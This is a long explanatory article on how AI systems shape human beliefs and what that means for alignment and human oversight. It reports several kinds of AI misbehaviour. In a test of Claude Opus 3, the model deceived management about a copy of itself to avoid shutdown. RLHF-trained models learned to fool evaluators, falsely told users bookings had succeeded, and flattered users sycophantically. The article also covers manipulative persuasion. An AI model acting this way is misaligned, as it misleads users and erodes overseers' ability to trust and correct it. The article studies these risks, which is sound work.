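# AI Influence on Human Beliefs and Psychology: What It Means for Alignment and Oversight

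## What influence, alignment and oversight mean

AI systems change what people believe, feel and decide when they answer a factual question, give advice, keep someone company or help write a document. Much of this influence is harmless or welcome. It matters for AI safety because most plans for keeping AI under control rely at some point on human judgement, which AI systems can also change.

A crude case became public in May 2025. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about other things. Newsday (2025) described exchanges that began with video games, baseball and the return of the HBO name. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and Grok replied with a paragraph about attacks on white farmers. Musk had often voiced similar views,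 and the South African government strongly denies that any genocide is taking place. xAI said that an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation.

Grok also gave inconsistent explanations of its own. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, reported a reply that attributed the remarks to an instruction that conflicted with Grok's design. Engadget's *Grok gave X users its opinion on ‘white genocide’ in South Africa* (2025) described another that cited both xAI's training and a glitch. A chatbot's account of why it behaved as it did is weak evidence. Golbeck argued more convincingly that somebody had probably written the points in, because chatbot answers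 normally vary and these were nearly identical in substance.

### Where influence comes from

In the South Africa episode, someone ordered the influence, whether or not xAI's management approved. Such an order can be much harder to notice when it removes information, because users have little chance of noticing a missing source. Fortune (2025) reported that, three months earlier, Grok had briefly ignored sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder confirmed that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone.

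A model can also aim to influence people, in a sense that need not imply it has a mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) attributes intent to a system when its behaviour makes sense as the product of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 3. Researchers told the model to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that it would soon be shut down and replaced. When "management" asked how a copy of the model had turned up on another server, the model wrote in its reasoning that an open admission might lead them to find another way to shut it down. To defend the goal the researchers had given it, the model then chose on its own to deceive management with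 a vague and misleading answer.

An AI system can influence people without its designers wanting it to and without planning to do so itself. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender system that learns to maximise viewing time. It may steer people into a long video series because they dislike abandoning something they have already spent hours watching. Training can produce this behaviour simply by creating an incentive for it, meaning that the behaviour raises the reward the system receives during training.

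Real cases can mix these sources. In July 2025 Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler" while a new directive was in its prompt. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the data ethics teacher Patrick Hall said the prompt changes appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic material, which is common in the unfiltered online data used to train models. The fact that someone wrote the directive does not show that anyone wanted this result.

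Experimenters can partly separate the sources. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave a model a hidden goal in conversations with volunteers. In one condition, they told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, which measures capability, or what a model can do when told to. In another, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive, which comes closer to measuring propensity, or what a model tends to do unprompted.

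The remedy depends on where the influence comes from. Publishing a system prompt exposes the instructions in it but doesn't change habits the model learned in training.

### Persuasion, manipulation and the disputed line

Persuasion is changing someone's mind by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses the word this way. Manipulation is changing someone's beliefs or choices by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning, for example by deceiving them. Unintended influence is a change in a person's beliefs or feelings that neither the developer nor the model aimed at.

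Many researchers use "persuasion" more broadly. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it to cover both manipulation and "rational persuasion". So when researchers report a persuasive effect in an experiment, they have usually shown that people changed their minds, but not whether they did so for good reasons.

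Selective use of true facts is hard to classify as either persuasion or manipulation. For example, a chatbot might cite only accurate studies of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but choose the ones that go against each user's view. This resembles persuasion in that the user can inspect each reason and reject it. However, the user does not know that somebody is trying to change their mind, or what the chatbot left out, and Carroll and colleagues treat such covertness as one of the marks that separate manipulation from persuasion. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, give the selective use of facts as their example of why there may be "no bright line" between the two. El-Sayed and colleagues also find the distinction hard to maintain in practice, since a fitness coach may cite sound evidence on exercise and shame the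 client in the same session.

Jones and Bergen report a philosophical account on which a persuaded person understands how and why their beliefs changed and endorses the result. One possible test, then, is whether the user would keep the new opinion after learning how the chatbot had picked its studies. The European Commission's guidelines take a similar approach. According to DLA Piper (2025), they treat an appeal to reason and emotion as "lawful persuasion" when it explains the AI system's objectives and functioning. Under both tests, selecting evidence can be acceptable, as it is for lawyers and teachers, depending on whether the person knows about it.

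There is also disagreement about whether manipulation requires intent. Some philosophers define it as intentional, so they exclude unintended influence, however badly it exploits someone. El-Sayed and colleagues instead define it by what an output is likely to do to a person's decision-making. The EU's AI Act does not require intent either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's ban on manipulative techniques applies when distorted behaviour is the "objective or the effect", but only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Akbulut and colleagues do not require any further harm. They count manipulation as a harm in itself because it subverts the person's deliberation, and they assess harmful outcomes separately.

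### Alignment and how developers train for it

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, or what is good for people. Whether a system counts as aligned can depend on whose intentions are used, which the definition leaves open. In May 2025, Grok roughly followed the employee's instruction. xAI said this violated its policies, and it plainly did not serve a user who had asked about baseball.

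The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes as foundational and in use at all the leading labs. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. People then judge samples of its answers, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict those judgements. Further training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. This way, nobody has to write down exactly what a good answer is. But *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that the method assumes that raters recognise good performance and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, is a familiar sign that ratings don't always match quality. Developers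 also replace or supplement human ratings with ratings by another AI that follows a set of principles written by people.

### Four places where human judgement is the check

Oversight means people checking, correcting or stopping AI systems, and an overseer is anyone whose judgement is part of that process. Human judgement serves as a check in four places.

It enters earliest in training, when people rate answers. Users can take part without thinking of themselves as raters, because developers can use their interactions for further training (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). A rater's mistake becomes part of what the model learns to do, so it affects more than one conversation.

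Once a system is in use, people review its outputs and approve its actions. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, often stop to ask the user for permission, so users do some of the oversight themselves. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the AI Act requires, among other things, that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its outputs, intervene, override it and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

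Before any of that, someone has to test the model and decide whether to release it. Safety researchers run evaluations, outside auditors may examine the results, and executives or regulators weigh them. Some developers prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The study by Akbulut and colleagues is part of this kind of work. It extends results that Google published in the model card, or public fact sheet, for Gemini 3 Pro. The Claude Opus 3 test shows how the check could fail, because in that scenario the model gave a misleading answer when its overseers asked what had happened.

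The widest check is public and political control. Voters, legislators, courts and journalists influence what companies may build and what they must disclose. For instance, the European Parliament pushed to extend the AI Act's ban beyond subliminal techniques to manipulative and deceptive ones. Public attention also helped stop Grok's odd replies, which had largely ended within about a day, but those replies were very easy to spot.

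### When the system shapes its judge

All four checks assume that the thing under judgement has not shaped the judge's beliefs. What follows when it has?

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) write that, to keep the problem tractable, alignment researchers have assumed that human goals are stable, settled in advance and independent of any interaction with the AI. Kirk and colleagues argue that human preferences have none of these properties, least of all in a long relationship with a system that adapts to its user.

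Approval is evidence that work is sound only if flawed work is less likely to be approved. Suppose a reviewer approves 95 of every 100 sound outputs and 10 of every 100 flawed ones. A sound output is then 9.5 times as likely to be approved as a flawed one. If the system's confident explanations lead the same reviewer to approve 50 of every 100 flawed outputs, a sound output is only 1.9 times as likely to be approved. The reviewer may feel just as sure as before, and a company that watched only the overall approval rate would see it rise and think the system had improved.

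Influence can weaken a judge without changing the judge's opinions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of automated systems wears down the attention and skill that checking requires. Influence can also make a judge better. A reviewer who learns from a model why a piece of code is unsafe will catch more flaws afterwards. A change in beliefs helps if the new beliefs are more accurate than the old ones, but the judge can't easily tell whether they are, especially when the system is also the judge's main source of information.

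How often AI systems weaken the judgment of the people who evaluate them is an empirical question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found many laboratory studies in which AI changed people's beliefs, but limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or effective outside the laboratory. Researchers disagree about whether influence on people is a central alignment problem or one risk among many.

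### How to read an experiment on influence

Much of the evidence comes from randomized experiments, which assign people to conditions by chance. This makes the groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute later differences between them to the treatment. For example, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot, let people use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the conversation offered an opening. A control group used the ordinary chatbot. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

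Eight weeks of quiet argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally differ, and the effect is a simple fraction:

effect = (average in treated group − average in control group) ÷ standard deviation

On the study's five-point scale, 0.034 is about 0.05 points and 0.36 is about 0.49 points. For political attitudes, the larger figure is big and the smaller one is tiny, comparable to the effect of campaign advertisements on how favourably people view a candidate.

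The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from almost zero to 0.069 for the quiet treatment and from 0.305 to 0.412 for the open conversation. The quiet treatment therefore probably had an effect, but a small one.

The 0.034 average covers everyone in the treated group, including the 40% who never encountered a mention of basic income. Assignment to the quiet chatbot raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued the assigned side. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 on the people the treatment reached, which is still far below 0.36.

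A measured effect also depends on what the control group did. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, control participants read information cards slanted towards one option, so the measured effect is what conversation with the model added beyond the cards alone.

Percentage points need the most care, because authors use them for different things. Velez and colleagues recast one of their questions as a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. Quiet argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, with an interval that includes zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21. These figures are shares of people. Simon describes a British study in which conversations with AI moved attitudes by an average of about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a 40-point rise in people's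 error rate in a sabotage experiment and a 16.5-point fall in belief in conspiracy theories. Although both are in percentage points, the larger figure is not evidence that sabotage is easier than reducing belief in conspiracy theories.

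## How training on human approval rewards influence

The people who rate a model's answers during training are the earliest human check on it. Developers collect these ratings hoping to get better answers, but training rewards only the raters' approval. A model can gain more approval by improving its answers or by changing how people judge them, and training reinforces both.

### From ratings to a trained model

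The reward model in RLHF usually learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer a score, r, chosen so that differences in score predict the raters' choices. In the widely used Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance. If A leads by one point, raters choose it about 73% of the time.

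Training against these scores starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, state the usual objective, which in words is

maximise: (average predicted approval) − (1/β) × (drift from the starting model)

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities for different answers have moved from the starting model's. The penalty makes the model less likely to lose what it learned earlier as training raises its score. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training pushes the model harder toward high scores. The formula doesn't take into account whether an answer is true or how it won approval.

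The objective has an exact solution for an idealised model that can learn any probability distribution over answers. Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 73% of comparisons, so its score, r, is one point higher. With β at 1, the trained model agrees 40% of the time. With β at 2 it agrees 65% of the time, and with β at 3 it agrees 83% of the time, which is more often than the raters preferred agreement.

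### Approval without better answers

An answer can win approval by sounding convincing as well as by agreeing with the rater. In an invented batch of 100 answers, 60 are correct. Raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, which makes 54 + 12 = 66 approvals. Training then makes the answers more convincing without changing their accuracy. Raters now approve 95% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, or 57 + 24 = 81 approvals. A developer who tracks approval sees a gain of 15, but 12 of those additional approvals are for wrong answers. The share of approved answers that are correct falls from 82% to 70%. Tired or deskilled raters would also approve more wrong answers, and training would then reward those answers.

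Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found this pattern with real evaluators. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge the answer to each question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF.

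For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly written a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

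| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. On the programming task, the evaluators put more effort into checking the RLHF model's programs than the earlier model's, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

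The evaluators' comments help explain the mistakes. Before RLHF, the reading model made up evidence that was sometimes irrelevant, and it might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF, it still made up evidence, but it argued consistently and produced plausible statistics. The programs became harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Some incorrect programs then passed every test the evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests in training.

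For comparison, the researchers trained the models again but rewarded them only when the answer was correct or the program passed every available test. Correctness went up, approval rose slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than in the main runs. The gap between what the original reward measured and what was true therefore appears to have caused most of the misleading behaviour, which reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain.

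The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had limited time. Experts with more time might catch more errors, though commercial feedback often comes from people who spend less time than these evaluators did. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, which may make the behaviour harder to detect. The researchers adapted a method that had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on their own RLHF model.

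### When the users are the raters

Developers can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in chat. This feedback is free, and it comes from people the model may have a lot of information about. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they trained the model towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones.

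In one setting, simulated users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool's output, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users of a therapy chatbot wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and some rewarded the model for encouraging them. When only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

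The targeting follows from the reward, because sensible advice earned the better rating from 98% of users and encouragement earned it from the other 2%. A model that could tell the two groups apart therefore scored well with both. The model could tell them apart because the simulated users came with short descriptions, and those of the gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions did not reveal these traits. Existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original, since the benchmarks were unlikely to contain the cues that set off the behaviour.

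The researchers designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would, but it does show that a small number may be enough for a model to learn it. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot that remembers its users could also learn which tricks work on each of them.

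### Whose preferences count?

In one scenario that Williams and colleagues built, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. They designed it so that users who go ahead enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. The conversation had already changed what these users wanted by the time they gave the high ratings.

Standard reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), the reward depends instead on the person's state of mind, which the AI's own actions can alter. Their example is Bob, whom an AI can either expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. Bob at first rates exposure at −100. After one exposure Bob becomes a believer and rates further exposure at +100. Let leaving him alone count as zero,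 and suppose that the AI exposes him three times:

- If Bob rates each exposure as it happens, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100.
- If the original Bob rates all three, it is −300.
- If the converted Bob rates all three, it is +300.

Under two of these three ways of scoring, the AI should convert Bob. The arithmetic does not settle which version of Bob has the authority to judge, and intuitions depend on the example. If the AI had introduced Bob to exercise instead, the same scores could reflect good coaching.

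Standard RLHF most resembles the third option, because people rate an answer after reading it. On this view, flattery, an authoritative tone and the omission of awkward facts are ways to influence the rater before the rating. Using the earlier preferences instead can also cause problems, because a therapy chatbot that followed a client's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy thinking that the client would otherwise have come to question. Training the AI to look only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either, since clickbait can influence people in a single step.

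Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either left room for unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious objectives permits only behaviour that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, this rules out doing anything at all. The researchers are still moderately hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count.

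### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A thumbs-up usually records how a user feels right after an answer, which may differ from how the same user feels about it a month later. OpenAI ran into this difference with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. It released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday 27 April and started to restore the previous version the next day.

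OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days before the other, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to the later, more detailed account, OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and because the changes were released together, outsiders cannot tell how much of the shift toward sycophancy came from the thumbs data.

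OpenAI's release process did not stop the update. Its automated tests of behaviour looked good, but none of those used to decide on release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in it. The testers' concerns did not come from those ratings. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look good.

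### How much sycophancy comes from approval?

There is good evidence that people reward agreement. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people talk with a version of GPT-5 about a contested topic, such as the value of space exploration. The researchers assigned the model's side of the argument at random. Participants whose own opinion matched that side found the model more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive.

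Reward models learn some of this preference. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model produce several replies to each question and selected the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, the selected reply agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. Training on approval can therefore also make a model more honest where corrections score higher. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do, because people who hold a false belief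 will tend to like answers that share it.

Other researchers doubt that approval is the main cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They measured sycophancy by whether a model dropped correct answers under pressure, echoed the user's opinions and protected the user's self-image when giving advice. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four.

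That is strong evidence against blaming the preference stage alone, at least in models of this size. Human approval could still have had an indirect influence, because more capable models that had themselves been through preference training wrote many of the example answers. Those answers could have passed on a tendency to agree, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

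"Sycophancy" may also cover habits with different origins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models. Even before fine-tuning, a model's answer moved towards a claim in the prompt, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. That looks like something a model would learn from ordinary text. At that stage, models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected without giving a reason, but every version with later training showed this behaviour. Yang and colleagues found that even the earliest versions of their models often gave way, but their simulated users went on to offer justifications and citations. In both studies, sycophancy is a product of training, and ratings are only one of its sources.

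AI agents give users more occasions to object, because they work in many steps and often stop for feedback. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, simulated part of this process. Six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and a scripted user then contradicted each verdict. The models reversed themselves in 15.5% to 34% of cases, far more often from right to wrong than from wrong to right. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", they changed 4% to 11% of their answers. It is unclear how much accuracy the models lost, because the paper reports a drop of 6.3 points but its reversal figures imply about 13. The models did not use tools or carry out tasks, and all of them are now well behind the leading models. Other researchers have begun to test for sycophancy that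 persists in an agent's memory, as in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026).

### Would AI feedback or automatic checks solve it?

If human raters are the weak point, developers could replace them with an AI that grades answers against written principles. Such a grader might not share the raters' preference for answers that agree with them, and Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this approach. Its success depends on what the grader can detect. The reward model in ordinary RLHF is already an automated grader, and it inherits the raters' weaknesses because it is trained on their ratings.

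Williams and colleagues tried using a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter often missed this. Adding standard safety data improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy scenario, even when it made up three quarters of the training material.

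Verifiable rewards go further and replace opinion with a program that checks whether the code runs or the sum is right. The comparison run by Wen and colleagues supports this idea, since models that had to be correct misled people much less. However, their main programming run also used an automatic check, and its two simple tests taught the model to write code that fooled evaluators. The two runs differed in how much the check covered. In one example, the RLHF model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

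Incomplete checks can also reward false confidence. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) considers a model that has to say whether a piece of code is correct. Tests can prove that code is faulty but not that it is correct, so the model earns reward whenever it answers "correct" about a faulty program that the tests miss. Whether the model learns to bluff depends on the details of the reward, and two rewards with the same expected value at the start of training can lead to opposite results.

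Limited evidence suggests that training on checkable tasks can affect behaviour outside those tasks. In one of the three models that Yang and colleagues studied, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions after the base stage, 11.7 points, came during training with verifiable rewards. The other changes at that stage were small or mixed, so this effect may be specific to that model.

Even a perfect check for correct answers leaves other qualities unmeasured. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the reading model's arguments did not become convincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. This reduced the pressure to persuade, but people could not easily tell that the answers had improved. No program can grade advice about whether to leave a marriage or how to vote, so developers still need a person's judgement of such advice, or an AI's prediction of that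 judgement.

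## How AI changes minds in direct conversation

Training on approval can make a model persuasive even if no one asks it to be. To measure how persuasive models can be, researchers usually tell a model which view to defend, have it talk with a volunteer, and compare the volunteer's opinion before and after. This measures the model's capability to persuade when instructed, not its propensity to persuade unprompted.

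### AI against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders. Its four preregistered experiments involved 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

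The human persuaders included ordinary workers from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants, and the top performers from a persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 such workers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the proposals that everyone argued for. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In every group except the ordinary workers, the four best persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

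| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Average shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top tournament performers | £24 | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

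AI moved people by about 13 points on average, and no individual human did better. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups.

The researchers then tried to help the humans catch up. Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. AI's lead over them was still 4.1 points, down from 6.0 in the debaters' first experiment. (The 4.6 in the table compares them with AI's average over three experiments.)

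### Why the AI won

Before coaching, the debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains most of AI's advantage. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when it could write freely and about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The limits also lowered people's ratings of AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well AI understood them by only about 7.

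The number of claims is probably not the only thing that matters. The coaching results imply that the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. The 89% figure uses a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts the same as going from 20 to 40. On that scale, the step from the debaters' total to 12 is nearly as large as the step from 12 to 37, so if only the number of claims mattered, the slowed-down AI should have clearly won. Speed may also matter, because long, instant replies leave less time to think of objections. The limits changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The chat platform also prevented people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, which may have slowed the human persuaders more than real life would.

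It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive, because the data fit three explanations. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that answers a particular person's doubts, or the length of the list might make the case look strong. Someone whose doubts have been answered has a good reason to change their mind, unlike someone who is impressed by the length of the list.

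### More claims, less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, first reported the link between claims and persuasion. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The study ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, and gave models one of eight strategies. Telling models to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as framing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.

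Giving the model information about the person so it could tailor its arguments, which many people worry about, added less than half a point on average in these experiments. Training had a larger effect. The researchers built a reward model like the ones used in RLHF, but it predicted how far a reply would change someone's mind instead of whether they would approve of it. At each turn, it chose the reply it rated most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o from the previous year. A group without access to the largest models could therefore still build a highly persuasive one.

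Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that about 30% of claims were inaccurate for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, compared with 16% on average.

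The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Listeners also gave little sign of noticing errors. In the 2026 experiments, people were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match).

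### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, a persuasive model should be about as effective when it argues for a false conclusion as for a true one. The best-known evidence of AI persuasion comes from a model arguing for true conclusions. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory explained why, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the evidence they gave. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later.

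The journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper in June 2026. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that the public dataset contained stray rows. In September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,044 people, in which the fall in conspiracy belief was still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that two independent experiments at Dartmouth College had reproduced the result. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found the effect even when participants thought the AI was a human, so it does not depend on people seeing the AI as a neutral machine.

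In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Another model, used as a fact-checker, rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments false.

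The first two experiments used GPT-4o and allowed it to invent evidence. A version without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 and lowered it by 12.9. In both experiments, chance could explain the difference between the two directions, so truth had no clear advantage on average. But large changes toward the truth were more common in the first experiment, where 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

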